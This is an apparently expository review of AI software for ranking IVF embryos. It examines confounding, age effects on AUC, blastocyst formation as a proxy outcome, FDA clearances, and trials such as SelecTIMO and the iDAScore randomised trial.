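Loewke, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of an artificial intelligence model for ranking static images of blastocyst stage embryos*, tested the model on images from 11 US clinics. Doctors had transferred 5,923 of the blastocysts. The other 2,614 were not transferred because genetic testing showed they were aneuploid, meaning they had the wrong number of chromosomes. The model's AUC for predicting a fetal heartbeat was between 0.6 and 0.7, better than manual grading both overall and clinic by clinic. By repeatedly sampling the records at random, the team estimated that choosing embryos by AI would raise pregnancy rates by 5% to 12%, depending on the clinic. They predicted no gain at one clinic, which used a low-magnification microscope.

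A microscope can bias a model's predictions as well as blur its images. Suppose one clinic has a 60% pregnancy rate and a microscope that produces bright backgrounds, while another has a 40% rate and a microscope that produces grey ones. A model that used only the background would beat chance on the two clinics' combined data but do no better than chance within either clinic.

Pipettes in the images can cause the same trouble. An embryologist uses a fine glass tube called a holding micropipette to keep an embryo still during a biopsy, so a visible pipette suggests that the embryo had a genetic test. A model trained with aneuploid embryos labelled as failures might associate pipettes with failure. Among transferred embryos, a pipette could instead be a good sign, because a biopsied embryo that reached transfer had usually passed its test.

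Loewke and colleagues found bias from both sources and report that they mitigated it. They also found that the model relied largely on the features that embryologists already grade, which suggests that its scores depended mostly on the embryo. Alife Health (2022) mentioned the microscope and pipette checks in its announcement and said the findings would need confirmation in further clinical studies. The checks were worthwhile, but they cover only the confounders that somebody thought to look for. Comparing the model with manual grading inside each clinic is a broader safeguard because it removes most differences between clinics, though not differences between patients.

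The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Embryo Predict in May 2026, and the clearance summary (FDA, 2026) reports AUCs from LOTUS by equipment and clinic. The AUC was 0.74 with Olympus microscopes (109 patients), 0.72 with WATEC cameras (94) and 0.81 with EmbryoScope incubators (23), although 23 patients are too few to measure an AUC well. It was 0.72 at the two clinics that had supplied data for developing the model and 0.73 at the others, so the model seems to perform about as well at new clinics.

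### What age does to a pooled AUC

Embryo Predict's final score does not come from the picture alone. Six neural networks produce an image score, and a logistic regression then combines it with the patient's age, whether the eggs came from a donor, and the day of culture. In its standard form, a logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

log-odds of score = constant + a × image score + b × age + c × donor eggs + d × day

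Embryos from one retrieval have the same age and donor terms, so these cancel when you subtract one embryo's log-odds from another's. The order depends only on the image score and the day, which can differ because some siblings become blastocysts on day 5 and others on day 6. (Age can matter if a patient has frozen embryos from retrievals several years apart.)

Age can still raise the AUC a great deal. Take 100 embryos from younger patients, of which 60 lead to a pregnancy, and 100 from older patients, of which 20 do. A model ignores the pictures and gives every embryo in the younger group the same high score and every embryo in the older group the same low score. There are 80 successes and 120 failures, which make 9,600 pairs:

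- In 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs, the success is from the younger group and the failure from the older one, so the model is right.
- In 20 × 40 = 800 pairs, it is the other way round, and the model is wrong.
- In the other 4,000 pairs, both embryos are from the same group and tie, which counts as half right.

The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71, which is slightly above the range that Loewke and colleagues reported for a model that does use embryo data. But the model here gives all of a patient's embryos the same score, so it can't rank them.

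If the model also used a weak image score that ranked a success above a failure 60% of the time within each age group, but still ranked every younger patient's embryo above every older patient's, the AUC would rise to (4,800 + 0.6 × 4,000) / 9,600 = 0.75. Someone who saw only the 0.75 would overestimate how well the model could choose among one patient's embryos.

Kragh and Karstoft made the general point in 2021 that adding age usually improves a model's overall AUC but may not change how it ranks one patient's embryos. Some papers overlook this. For example, *An artificial intelligence model (euploid prediction algorithm) can predict embryo ploidy status* calls the AUC the most suitable benchmark for how well a model ranks embryos by their chance of being euploid.

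Age can also make a model worse at ranking one patient's embryos if it outweighs the other inputs. PREFER is a British model that predicts whether an embryo is euploid from the timing of its development and clinical information about the patient, then classes it as low, moderate or high risk. *Association between a morphokinetic ploidy prediction model risk score and miscarriage and live birth* (2023) tested it on 3,587 single transfers at nine UK clinics. Miscarriage rates were 12% in the low-risk group, 14% in the moderate and 22% in the high. However, the high-risk embryos came from older eggs, and patients of the same age mostly got the same risk category, so the model could not rank a patient's embryos effectively. In a version that used only the timings, the risk category was no longer associated with miscarriage. It was still associated with live birth, as 50% of low-risk embryos led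 to a birth, compared with 38% of high-risk ones.

Embryo Predict avoids the worst of this because its score is continuous, so siblings rarely tie, but age still changes the distance between their scores. Suppose one embryo's image adds 0.5 more to the log-odds than its sibling's. If the weaker embryo scores 0.50, the better one scores 0.62. If the patient is older and the weaker embryo scores 0.10, the better one scores only 0.15. Loewke and colleagues found that differences below 0.1 may not be clinically meaningful. If a clinic applied that rule to the final score, it would act on the difference between the images for the first patient but ignore the same difference for the second.

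### Accuracy by age group, and its use in counselling

Calculating the AUC separately for each age group removes most of the effect of age. Berntsen and colleagues did this for the first version of iDAScore, which might detect age from the video. On transferred embryos, the AUCs for four age groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.67 for all ages together. Age can't have contributed much to the 0.67, or the AUCs within age groups would have been clearly lower.

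*Comparing prediction of ongoing pregnancy and live birth outcomes* (Kato, Ueno and colleagues, 2021) found a steep rise with age for KIDScore, Vitrolife's older scoring tool. The study analysed 2,486 transfers at a Tokyo clinic that had not used the score to choose embryos. The table gives the results, with the gap calculated from the two heartbeat rates.

| Age | Heartbeat rate, lowest scores (1.0–3.6) | Heartbeat rate, highest scores (8.1–9.9) | Gap in points | AUC for live birth |
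|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 26.5% | 50.0% | 23.5 | 0.596 |
| 35–37 | 20.2% | 52.2% | 32.0 | 0.640 |
| 38–40 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 25.4 | 0.646 |
| 41–42 | 8.6% | 36.4% | 27.8 | 0.679 |
| 43 and over | 3.1% | 27.7% | 24.6 | 0.768 |

Chang takes the last column as a sign that AI embryo selection may help older patients most, while acknowledging that the argument rests on this one retrospective study. The gap column shows no such trend. Transferring a top-scoring embryo instead of a bottom-scoring one is associated with about 24 more pregnancies per 100 transfers in both the youngest and the oldest group. The AUC is higher in the oldest group because low-scoring embryos there almost never succeed, which makes the relative difference ninefold instead of twofold. Selection could plausibly help older patients more because their embryos vary more, as more of them have chromosome errors, but these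 patients also have fewer embryos to choose from. The study also doesn't measure any advantage of AI over embryologists, because KIDScore itself relies on embryologists' grades.

Defenders of pooled accuracy can reply that clinics also tell patients what their chances are, and that age belongs in a model used for that purpose. In Kato's data, a top-scoring embryo from a patient of 43 or over had about the same chance of a heartbeat (27.7%) as a bottom-scoring one from a patient under 35 (26.5%). That comparison could help either patient decide whether to pay for another egg retrieval, though it doesn't help them choose an embryo. Kato and colleagues suggest that such estimates could temper older patients' expectations and ease younger patients' worries. Kragh and Karstoft also treat ranking and prediction as separate, legitimate aims.

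This is a good reply, but the AUC is the wrong evidence for it. Halving all of a model's predictions, so that a 60% chance became 30%, would not change its AUC. Counselling needs a *calibrated* model, meaning that about 40% of the embryos given a 40% chance succeed. In Alife's calibration tests, pregnancy rates generally rose with the score, which is a weaker property than calibration. The FDA summary describes the score as "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy", so clinics shouldn't present it to patients as a percentage chance.

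### ROVER: 438 embryos in 1,257 simulated patients

Alife's second study, ROVER, tried to imitate the choice a clinic makes. The company took 438 transferred embryos with known outcomes, 274 of which had led to a heartbeat, and randomly grouped them into 1,257 panels, each representing a simulated patient. Embryos in the same panel were matched on age category, race and genetic-testing status. Five embryologists each picked the best embryo in every panel by morphology. The software also selected one embryo from each panel. The researchers then checked the recorded outcomes of the chosen embryos.

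The software's picks had led to a pregnancy in 62.3% of panels and the embryologists' picks in 61.0%. The difference of 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 3.9) met the study's test for noninferiority but was far smaller than the gain of 5% to 12% that the development study had predicted.

Matching removes the easiest shortcuts because it never compares an embryo from a 29-year-old with one from a 43-year-old, or a euploid embryo with an untested one. A little age information may remain, since the oldest category ran from 38 to 46, but it is unclear whether Alife's team entered age when it calculated the scores for ROVER.

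The embryos in a panel still came from different patients. One patient may have had a healthier uterus or attended a better clinic, so the "right" choice sometimes had nothing to do with the embryo. This adds noise, and it can also favour the software if pictures from more successful clinics have a recognisable look. Embryologists had also presumably chosen most of these embryos as the best their patients had at the time, so ROVER mainly compared different patients' first choices, whereas a clinic has to compare the first and second choices of the same patient.

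Picking embryos at random might have done slightly better than either the software or the embryologists. Of the 438 embryos, 62.6% had led to a pregnancy, so random picking would have had about that success rate if each embryo appeared in about the same number of panels. The FDA summary doesn't give the number of appearances, so the true rate for random picking could be lower. Still, being noninferior to the embryologists means little if they had hardly any skill at this task.

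One advantage of the simulated panels was that every embryo had a known outcome, so the researchers could score the cases in which the software and the embryologists chose differently. All five embryologists agreed in 822 panels, and the software disagreed with them in 255 of these. Its picks had led to pregnancy in 63.1% of the 255, compared with 54.5% for the embryologists' picks. That lead of 22 pregnancies is larger than the software's average lead over the whole study, which was about 17. So in the 435 panels where the embryologists disagreed among themselves, and where a clinic would be most likely to want a second opinion, the software must have done about 1 percentage point worse than their average.

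Reusing embryos also makes ROVER look more precise than it was. Its 1,257 panels each had at least two embryos but drew on only 438 in total, so each embryo appeared at least almost six times on average. If a high-scoring embryo happened to implant, that one implantation might have counted as six successes for the software. The published interval for the software's pregnancy rate is 2.7 points either way, which is what 1,257 separate embryos would give. With 438 separate embryos, it would be about 4.5 points. The interval for the difference between the software and the embryologists is harder to correct because both often picked the same embryo, but the correct interval is probably also wider than the published one.

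### Siblings and euploid transfers

Testing a model on euploid embryos removes much of the confounding by age, since age affects embryos largely through chromosome errors. Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automation in IVF*, did this for iDAScore version 1.0 at a clinic in Rome that had supplied none of its training data. Across 808 transfers, the score's AUC for live birth was 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the embryologists' grades. This is better evidence that the score measures something about the embryo itself than a pooled AUC on untested embryos would be. However, the AUC compares embryos from different patients, so it can still be confounded by the condition of the uterus and other differences between patients.

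The team also compared sibling embryos. In 587 cycles with both euploid and aneuploid embryos, iDAScore ranked a euploid embryo first 63% of the time. Embryologists did so 47% of the time, but in another 29% of cycles they tied euploid and aneuploid embryos for first place. Breaking those ties at random would have raised their figure to about 61%. Guessing alone succeeds half the time when a cycle has one embryo of each kind. Bamford and colleagues report a clearer advantage for algorithms in *A comparison of morphokinetic models and morphological selection*. At nine UK clinics, algorithms based on developmental timing prioritised euploid embryos better than embryologists did.

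Testing how well a model ranks one patient's embryos is harder with births, because doctors transfer sibling embryos one after another and often stop after a success. In 202 cycles with at least two euploid embryos and at least one birth, Cimadomo and colleagues estimated that choosing by iDAScore would have led to a successful embryo sooner than the embryologists' choices in 15% of cycles and later in 3%. In another 29% (59 cycles), the embryologists' choice had led to a birth while the embryo iDAScore ranked highest was still frozen, so nobody could tell whether that embryo would have worked.

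The missing cases could reverse the result. The 15% and 3% correspond to about 30 and 6 cycles, so the software and the embryologists would be tied if 24 of the 59 frozen favourites would have failed. In this study, 55% of all euploid transfers did not produce a birth. At that rate, about 32 of the 59 would have failed, putting the embryologists ahead. Cimadomo and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may favour the software and call for a randomised trial.

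### A before-and-after study in the UK

Calendar time can also be a confounder. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, an abstract separate from the review of the same title by Maresca and colleagues, reports a study of 1,187 patients at six UK clinics in 2023 and early 2024. The clinics used conventional grading in one six-month phase and iDAScore version 1.0 in another. The clinical pregnancy rate was 38.1% with conventional grading and 45.7% with iDAScore, and the abstract concludes that AI-assisted selection significantly improves pregnancy rates.

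The researchers adjusted for age, body mass index, a hormone that indicates how many eggs a patient has left, and the cause of infertility. The abstract lists no adjustment for clinic or date. If the clinics all switched at the same time, no adjustment could separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed between the phases, such as a new culture medium or a more experienced embryologist. The overall pregnancy rate could also change if the share of patients from each clinic shifted. Suppose half the clinics have a 50% pregnancy rate and the other half 30%. If the clinics with the higher rate treat 40% of the patients in the first phase and 60% in the second, the overall rate rises from 38% to 42% even though no clinic has improved.

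The study deserves little weight for now. Its entry in CORE, an online index of research papers, lists no journal, and no full paper seems to have appeared. Its result also fits poorly with the randomised trial of iDAScore by Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*. The pregnancy rate in that trial was 1.7 percentage points lower with the software, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was a gain of 4.3 points.

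## Eeva and CHLOE BLAST: clearance on reaching the blastocyst stage

Companies can validate software that predicts a laboratory outcome without waiting for pregnancies or facing the problem of selective labels. Eeva and CHLOE BLAST use video of an embryo's first days to predict on day 3 whether it will be a blastocyst by day 5. The FDA allowed both products onto the US market based on evidence about that prediction, without evidence that using them leads to more pregnancies.

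Reaching the blastocyst stage is a proxy outcome, an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. It is a natural choice because an embryo must become a blastocyst before it can become a child, but many blastocysts don't become children.

### A device class built around Eeva

Under US law, a new medical device normally starts in class III, the strictest class, and needs full premarket approval unless it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Eeva (short for early embryo viability assessment), from the Californian company Auxogyn, had no such equivalent. According to the Federal Register's *Classification of the Assisted Reproduction Embryo Image Assessment System* (2015), the FDA placed it in class III on 3 August 2012. Auxogyn asked for a lower class later that month, and in June 2014 the agency moved Eeva to class II and created a new device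 category for it.

Any later product in the class must meet a set of "special controls":

- Clinical testing must show that the device is safe and effective "to predict embryo development", with accuracy figures for embryos and for patients.
- The company must validate its software and analyse the hazards.
- Laboratory tests must cover matters such as light exposure, the growth of mouse embryos in the device, and whether the algorithm gives reproducible predictions.
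- The label must summarise the clinical testing and give instructions and warnings.

Pregnancy and birth do not appear in any of the controls. The FDA defines the class as devices that help with choosing embryos for transfer, so a company can show that its software predicts development and then sell it for choosing embryos. Companies can provide more evidence than the controls require. Embryo Predict, which the FDA cleared under the same regulation, had a randomised trial with pregnancy as an outcome.

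### The evidence for each product

Eeva photographs embryos every five minutes inside the incubator. Its software measures the time from the first cell division to the second, and from the second to the third. It rates the embryo's chance of becoming a blastocyst "High" if both times fall within set windows, and "Low" otherwise.

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Eeva™ System* describes Auxogyn's main study, which covered 54 patients. Five embryologists predicted which embryos would become blastocysts from the day-3 grades and the age of the patient or egg donor. They then repeated their predictions with Eeva's results added, following set rules for combining the two. Nobody used the predictions in treatment.

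CHLOE BLAST comes from Fairtility, an Israeli company. It is cloud software that uses a neural network to analyse video from one model of Vitrolife's EmbryoScope incubator and gives each embryo a score. The FDA cleared it on 15 August 2025 as substantially equivalent to Eeva 2.0. The clearance summary, which a medical-software consultancy republished as Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST* (2025), describes two tests. (KIDScore D3, another product in the class, also predicts blastocyst formation, according to Innolitics.)

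Fairtility first tested the algorithm alone on 1,726 embryos from one site in the United States and one in Norway. The AUC was 0.88 overall, 0.81 for normally fertilised embryos and 0.74 for those graded good or fair. As with iDAScore's 0.95, easy cases raised the overall figure. The 0.74 matters most because embryologists are supposed to use the score only after they have chosen the embryos suitable for transfer. Fairtility had required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 0.8, but for good and fair embryos the upper end was 0.78.

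The clinical study followed Auxogyn's design closely. It used videos of 703 embryos from 59 women treated at three US sites in 2020 and 2021. Three embryologists graded the embryos, and five others made predictions from the grades and the woman's age. At least two weeks later, the same five repeated the task with the CHLOE score added. These are the results of both companies' studies for embryos graded good or fair:

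| Measure | Eeva study, grades alone | Eeva study, with Eeva | CHLOE study, grades alone | CHLOE study, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 1.66 | 2.56 | 3.77 | 5.67 |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 45% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| Specificity | 39% | 76% | 24.6% | 44.4% |
| Became blastocysts, of those predicted to | 43% | 54% | 56.9% | 62.9% |
| Stopped, of those predicted to stop | 68% | 68% | 67.5% | 72.1% |

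Sensitivity is the share of eventual blastocysts that the embryologists correctly predicted, and specificity is the same share for arrested embryos. The odds ratio divides the odds of reaching the blastocyst stage for embryos they expected to reach it by the odds for embryos they expected to arrest. With Eeva, those odds were 54 to 46 and 32 to 68, a ratio of about 2.5. The same calculation for CHLOE BLAST gives about 4.4 with the score and 2.7 without it, lower than the published 5.67 and 3.77. Fairtility's statistical model presumably allowed for repeated judgements of the same embryos.

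Both products led embryologists to reject more embryos. In the CHLOE study, about 53 of every 100 good or fair embryos became blastocysts and 47 stopped developing (calculated from the reported percentages). With grades alone, embryologists correctly rejected about 12 of the 47 and wrongly rejected 6 of the 53. With the score, they correctly rejected 21 and wrongly rejected 8. The extra correct rejections are worth the extra wrong ones if the wrongly rejected embryos are frozen rather than discarded. Eeva's label includes an instruction to decide which embryos to freeze from appearance alone, so a wrong prediction should not cause an embryo to be discarded.

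The main test in each study was very easy to pass, since the company only had to show an odds ratio above 1 for predictions made with its product. Fairtility's embryologists already had an odds ratio of 3.77 (confidence interval 2.97 to 4.79) without the score, so the study would have succeeded even if they had ignored the score.

The score probably helped, because the odds ratio rose for all five embryologists. However, they never saw the embryos. In a clinic with a time-lapse incubator, an embryologist can watch the video and may already notice some of what the software detects, so the study could overstate the benefit.

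Results per patient are closer to the choice a clinic makes. In the CHLOE study, 56 of the women had at least one embryo that became a blastocyst. Each embryologist selected successfully for 45 to 47 of these women using grades alone, and for 49 to 52 with the score. But an embryologist could pick two embryos and succeeded if either became a blastocyst, whereas most clinics transfer one.

Both companies also looked at embryos that embryologists had placed in a patient's top two by grade alone. For these embryos, the odds ratio with Eeva was 2.26 (confidence interval 0.67 to 7.57), and the FDA accepted that this did not establish a benefit. With CHLOE BLAST it was 10.73 (6.19 to 18.60), compared with 3 (0.96 to 9.32) without the score. This is Fairtility's best evidence that its software can distinguish between embryos that already look good.

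### When a proxy can replace the real outcome

Eeva's label includes a precaution that its value for predicting implantation and live birth "has not been evaluated". The FDA accepted Eeva anyway, reasoning that a patient loses an IVF cycle if none of the embryos chosen for transfer can become a blastocyst. The agency also considered the risks small, because embryologists would use Eeva only on embryos they had already judged suitable and would probably freeze any good ones it rated poorly.

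This is a reasonable argument for letting clinics use the software, but it doesn't establish whether more patients would become pregnant, or how many. Blastocyst formation is bound to correlate with pregnancy, because embryos that stop developing never implant. But a proxy can replace the real outcome only if the *intervention's* effect on the proxy also leads to an effect on the outcome.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict version of this condition in 1989. It requires that once you know the proxy result, knowing which treatment the patient had does not help you predict the outcome any better. To meet this condition, Eeva must select blastocysts that implant as often as those an embryologist would have selected. If they implant less often, counting blastocysts exaggerates the benefit.

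A proxy failed badly in a famous medical case. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

For embryo selection, the calculation is simple:

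pregnancy rate = chance that the chosen embryo becomes a blastocyst × chance that such a blastocyst implants

Take a clinic where 60% of the embryos chosen on day 3 become blastocysts and 45% of those blastocysts implant. The pregnancy rate is 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. New software raises the 60% to 75%. What happens to pregnancies depends on how good the blastocysts are:

| Blastocysts chosen with the software | Pregnancy rate | Change |
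|---|---|---|
| All implant at 45% | 33.75% | +6.75 points |
| The extra 15 per 100 implant at 30%, the rest at 45% | 31.5% | +4.5 points |
| All implant at 36% | 27% | None |
| All implant at 30% | 22.5% | −4.5 points |

A 15-point improvement in the proxy therefore raises the pregnancy rate by at most 6.75 points, unless the software also picks better blastocysts. It might, if normal timing is a sign of general health, but it seems more likely that many of the extra blastocysts are borderline embryos that barely made it to day 5. Implantation rates varied widely across iDAScore's scores, which shows that blastocysts differ in quality.

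The bottom row of the table is an extreme case, and I know of no evidence that Eeva or CHLOE BLAST does anything like it. But a study that ends on day 5 would record the same success in all four rows.

### SelecTIMO: Eeva tested on pregnancies

The SelecTIMO trial, reported in *Clinical outcomes of uninterrupted embryo culture with or without time-lapse-based embryo selection* (Kieslinger, Vergouw and colleagues, 2023), tested Eeva's effect on pregnancy. It randomly assigned 1,731 couples from 15 Dutch fertility clinics to three groups. In the first group, embryos stayed undisturbed in a time-lapse incubator, and embryologists chose one on day 3 using both Eeva's score and the embryo's appearance. In the second, embryos also stayed undisturbed, but embryologists chose by appearance alone. In the control group, embryologists also chose by appearance alone, but took the embryos out of the incubator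 to examine them.

All three groups used the same make of incubator, so comparing the two undisturbed groups isolates the effect of Eeva. The couples and their doctors did not know which group each couple was in, but the embryologists had to know.

| Outcome | Eeva, undisturbed | Ordinary selection, undisturbed | Ordinary selection, removed for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 577 | 579 | 575 |
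| Ongoing pregnancy within 12 months | 50.8% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| Ongoing pregnancy after first fresh transfer, good-prognosis patients | 38.2% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Cumulative live birth | 48.7% | 48.4% | 48.2% |

The 12-month figures include frozen transfers and a few natural conceptions. Eeva made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes, and patients did not become pregnant sooner either.

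In *No benefit to pregnancy or livebirth by time-lapse-based embryo selection in IVF*, a commentary published with the trial, Bergh and Lundin (2023) said the trial's chief limitation was using ongoing pregnancy instead of live birth as the main outcome. The choice did no harm, because the live-birth results were almost identical. Ongoing pregnancy meant a heartbeat 10 to 12 weeks after egg retrieval, which is much closer to the real outcome than a proxy measured on day 5 and so leaves much less room for error. *Obstetric and perinatal outcomes from the follow-up* (2026) covers 827 women who had single babies and reports similar birth weights and rates of serious pregnancy complications in all three groups.

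Among women aged 39 and over, 40.0% had an ongoing pregnancy with Eeva, compared with 23.7% in the other undisturbed group. Kieslinger and colleagues warn that this difference may be due to chance, and I think it probably is. The comparison involves only 156 women, and the control group, which also had ordinary selection, reached 31.5%. Among women under 35, the rate was lower with Eeva (54.5%) than with ordinary selection (60.7%).

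SelecTIMO does not rule out an effect of Eeva. After the first fresh transfer, the difference in ongoing pregnancies between the two undisturbed groups was 0.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5.7 points worse to 6.3 points better. This interval includes the 4.5-point gain in the example above. The team designed the trial to detect a 7.5-point increase in cumulative pregnancies, which now looks very optimistic.

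Eeva also had few chances to change which embryo was transferred. Kieslinger and colleagues asked the embryologists in the Eeva group which embryo they would have chosen without it. Their choice matched Eeva's in 246 of 395 fresh transfers, so Eeva could have changed the choice in only the other 149. If it had raised the pregnancy rate by 10 percentage points in those 149 couples, there would have been about 15 more pregnancies, which would raise the rate across the whole group of 577 by 2.6 points. A trial of this size probably couldn't detect that increase.

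The trial also doesn't show why the evidence on blastocyst prediction didn't translate into more pregnancies, because nobody can observe whether an embryo becomes a blastocyst once a doctor transfers it on day 3. Eeva may have failed to pick more embryos that would become blastocysts from those that already looked good, which would fit its uncertain result on the top two. Or it may have picked more embryos that became blastocysts but then failed to implant.

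The FDA cleared CHLOE BLAST as equivalent to Eeva more than two years after these results came out. The trial tested a later version of Eeva (3.0 to 3.1) than the one Fairtility used for comparison, and CHLOE BLAST may well be the better predictor. But the special controls did not require Fairtility to show any effect on pregnancy, so the older product's disappointing pregnancy trial did not prevent clearance.

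### What happens when clinics wait until day 5

A clinic can find out without software which embryos become blastocysts by keeping them in the incubator for two more days. Illingworth and colleagues write in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* that most clinics now routinely transfer blastocysts, although SelecTIMO, registered in 2015, tested transfers on day 3. CHLOE BLAST is cleared for choosing embryos to transfer on day 3, which most clinics no longer do routinely.

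Trials comparing day-5 with day-3 transfer give a rough idea of what perfect blastocyst prediction could achieve. In *Cumulative live birth rate of a blastocyst versus cleavage stage embryo transfer*, Cornelisse, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,202 Dutch women with at least four embryos to one or the other. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reported that the live birth rate after the first fresh transfer was 37% in the day-5 group and 29.5% in the day-3 group. The rates after all transfers within a year were 58.9% and 58.4%. Women in the day-5 group needed fewer transfers per birth (1.55 instead of 1.82) and lost fewer pregnancies.

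So selecting on blastocyst formation increased births from the first transfer in this trial, but it hardly changed how many women had a baby within the year. Other results are more favourable. Mol, Hu and colleagues (2024) assigned 992 women to the same two strategies and found live birth rates of 74.8% with blastocysts and 66.3% with day-3 embryos after up to three transfers. Cochrane's *When trying to have a baby through assisted conception*, a 2026 review of 36 trials, concludes that day-5 transfer probably increases births from a fresh transfer and might slightly increase cumulative births, though confidence in the second finding is low.

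These trials are an imperfect guide to day-3 software. By day 5 an embryologist can also compare the blastocysts' grades, and the timing may suit the uterus better, so waiting could improve results more than perfect prediction on day 3 would. But two extra days in the incubator can also do harm. Some embryos that stop developing in the laboratory might have developed in the womb, as Cochrane notes, and more women may end up with nothing to transfer. This is the best remaining argument for a day-3 tool, since a patient with few embryos might prefer not to take the risk. Some of the "failures" used to test such a tool may also be wrongly labelled, because those embryos might have developed in the womb.

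The Dutch trial also found a harm that cannot be detected by counting blastocysts. Among single babies, moderately preterm birth was 1.87 times as common in the day-5 group (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 3.34). Longer culture may be the cause, in which case better selection on day 3 would not carry the same risk.

### The case for quick feedback

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use blastocyst formation. Every embryo that stays in the incubator until day 5 gets a result, whether or not anyone transfers it. This largely avoids the selective labels that distort iDAScore's training data, and it allows direct comparisons between one patient's embryos. The result also doesn't depend on the state of the uterus.

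Studies can also be much smaller. In the worked example, a trial would need about 150 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in blastocysts from 60% to 75%. To detect the resulting rise in pregnancies from 27% to 31.5%, it would need about 1,600 per group.

Kieslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be outdated by the time a trial that waits for the real outcome reports. Their own trial, SelecTIMO, recruited its first couple in 2017 and was published in 2023, by which time Eeva's day-3 task mattered to far fewer clinics. They argue that newer software is still unlikely to do much better because it works on the same principles, but their trial tested only one system, so it can't show whether they are right.

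A quick proxy such as blastocyst formation is most useful for rejecting bad software early. If a tool can't tell which good-looking embryos will become blastocysts, there is little reason to enrol thousands of patients to see whether it improves day-3 transfers. CHLOE BLAST has passed this kind of test, so it is a reasonable candidate for a pregnancy trial in patients who still have day-3 transfers.

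## The iDAScore randomised trial

Vitrolife has already tested iDAScore in a pregnancy trial, which CHLOE BLAST still lacks. Illingworth and colleagues reported it in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, and it was the first randomised trial of a deep-learning system for choosing embryos. They wanted to show that letting the software choose the first embryo would lower the pregnancy rate by less than 5 percentage points, but they couldn't. The clinical pregnancy rate was 46.5% with iDAScore and 48.2% with embryologists, and the confidence interval was too wide to exclude a loss of more than 5 points.

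### How the trial worked

Fourteen clinics in Australia, Denmark, Sweden and the UK enrolled 1,066 of 1,751 eligible women. All were under 42 and had at least two early blastocysts on day 5 (about five on average), so there was always a choice of embryo. Women using donor eggs or planning a genetic test of their embryos could not take part.

For each woman, an embryologist graded the blastocysts with the Gardner system, picked the best one by a priority scheme shared by all the clinics, and recorded the choice. A computer then assigned the woman to a group. In the control group, the doctor transferred the recorded choice and nobody ran iDAScore. In the AI group, the embryologist ran iDAScore version 1.2 and the doctor transferred the blastocyst with the highest score, even if the embryologist had picked a different one. Because the grading came first, an embryologist could not grade more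 carefully for one group than for the other. The woman and her doctor did not know her group until after the first transfer.

About two-thirds of the women had a fresh transfer. Most of the others had a *freeze-all* cycle, in which the laboratory freezes every usable embryo and the doctor transfers the first one later. The main outcome was clinical pregnancy after that one transfer. Illingworth and colleagues chose it over live birth because Vitrolife had trained iDAScore to predict clinical pregnancy.

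Neither group matched everyday practice exactly. Embryologists' habits normally differ between clinics, so the shared scheme may have made the comparator unusually good. In the trial the score alone decided, whereas Vitrolife's *iDAScore User manual* (2020) states that it may be used to support the embryologist's decision "but never as a substitute". Letting the score decide was a sensible way to measure the software's own performance. In a clinic that follows the manual, however, embryologists will sometimes overrule the score, so its effect on pregnancies, good or bad, should be smaller.

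Vitrolife paid for the trial and was its official sponsor. Its employees helped to design the study and write the paper, while independent organisations collected and analysed the data. Illingworth works for Virtus Health, the clinic group that helped create IVY. *With a click of a mouse button*, Vitrolife's press release about the trial, says that Virtus passed IVY to Vitrolife in April 2019 and that earlier validation of the technology used embryos from Virtus clinics in Australia and Denmark. The trial therefore tested the software partly in a setting where the technology had already been validated. David Gardner, who devised the grading system used for the control group, also co-wrote the paper. Most of these interests favoured a good result for iDAScore, which makes the disappointing result easier to believe.

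### The results

| Outcome after the first transfer | iDAScore | Embryologists | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical pregnancy | 248 of 533 (46.5%) | 257 of 533 (48.2%) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) |
| Clinical pregnancy, women over 35 | 85 of 228 (37.3%) | 89 of 228 (39.0%) | −1.8 (−11.1 to 7.6) |
| Live birth | 212 of 533 (39.8%) | 232 of 533 (43.5%) | −3.9 (−9.9 to 2.2) |

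(The birth counts give a difference of −3.8, slightly different from the published figure.)

Excluding the 64 women whose treatment deviated from the protocol hardly changed the result for clinical pregnancy. Adjusting for age, number of eggs, clinic and other factors gave a difference of −1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −5.8 to 2.8, whose lower end is still just outside the 5-point margin.

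The AI group had 9 fewer clinical pregnancies than the control group but 20 fewer births, because 36 of its pregnancies did not lead to a recorded live birth, compared with 25 in the control group. Chance could easily explain the extra losses, but the trial would not have recorded them if follow-up had ended once a fetal heartbeat was detected.

The result for women over 35 does not support Chang's suggestion that AI selection may help older patients most, but the interval is too wide to rule it out.

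iDAScore was clearly faster. Staff at three laboratories chose embryos for the same 38 patients by both methods, and the average time was 21 seconds with the software and 208 seconds by hand. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* gives these as times per embryo, but the clock ran from opening the patient's file to choosing an embryo, so they are times per patient. The saving is about three minutes each, or 52 hours a year for a clinic with 1,000 patients. A clinic that follows the manual would save less, because the manual tells the user to assess all the relevant embryos before deciding.

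### Why this does not show that iDAScore is worse

To show that iDAScore was worse than the embryologists, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below zero, but it extended to 4.3 points above. Per 1,000 patients, the data fit anything from 77 fewer pregnancies with iDAScore to 43 more. (With a margin of 8 points, the same data would have passed.)

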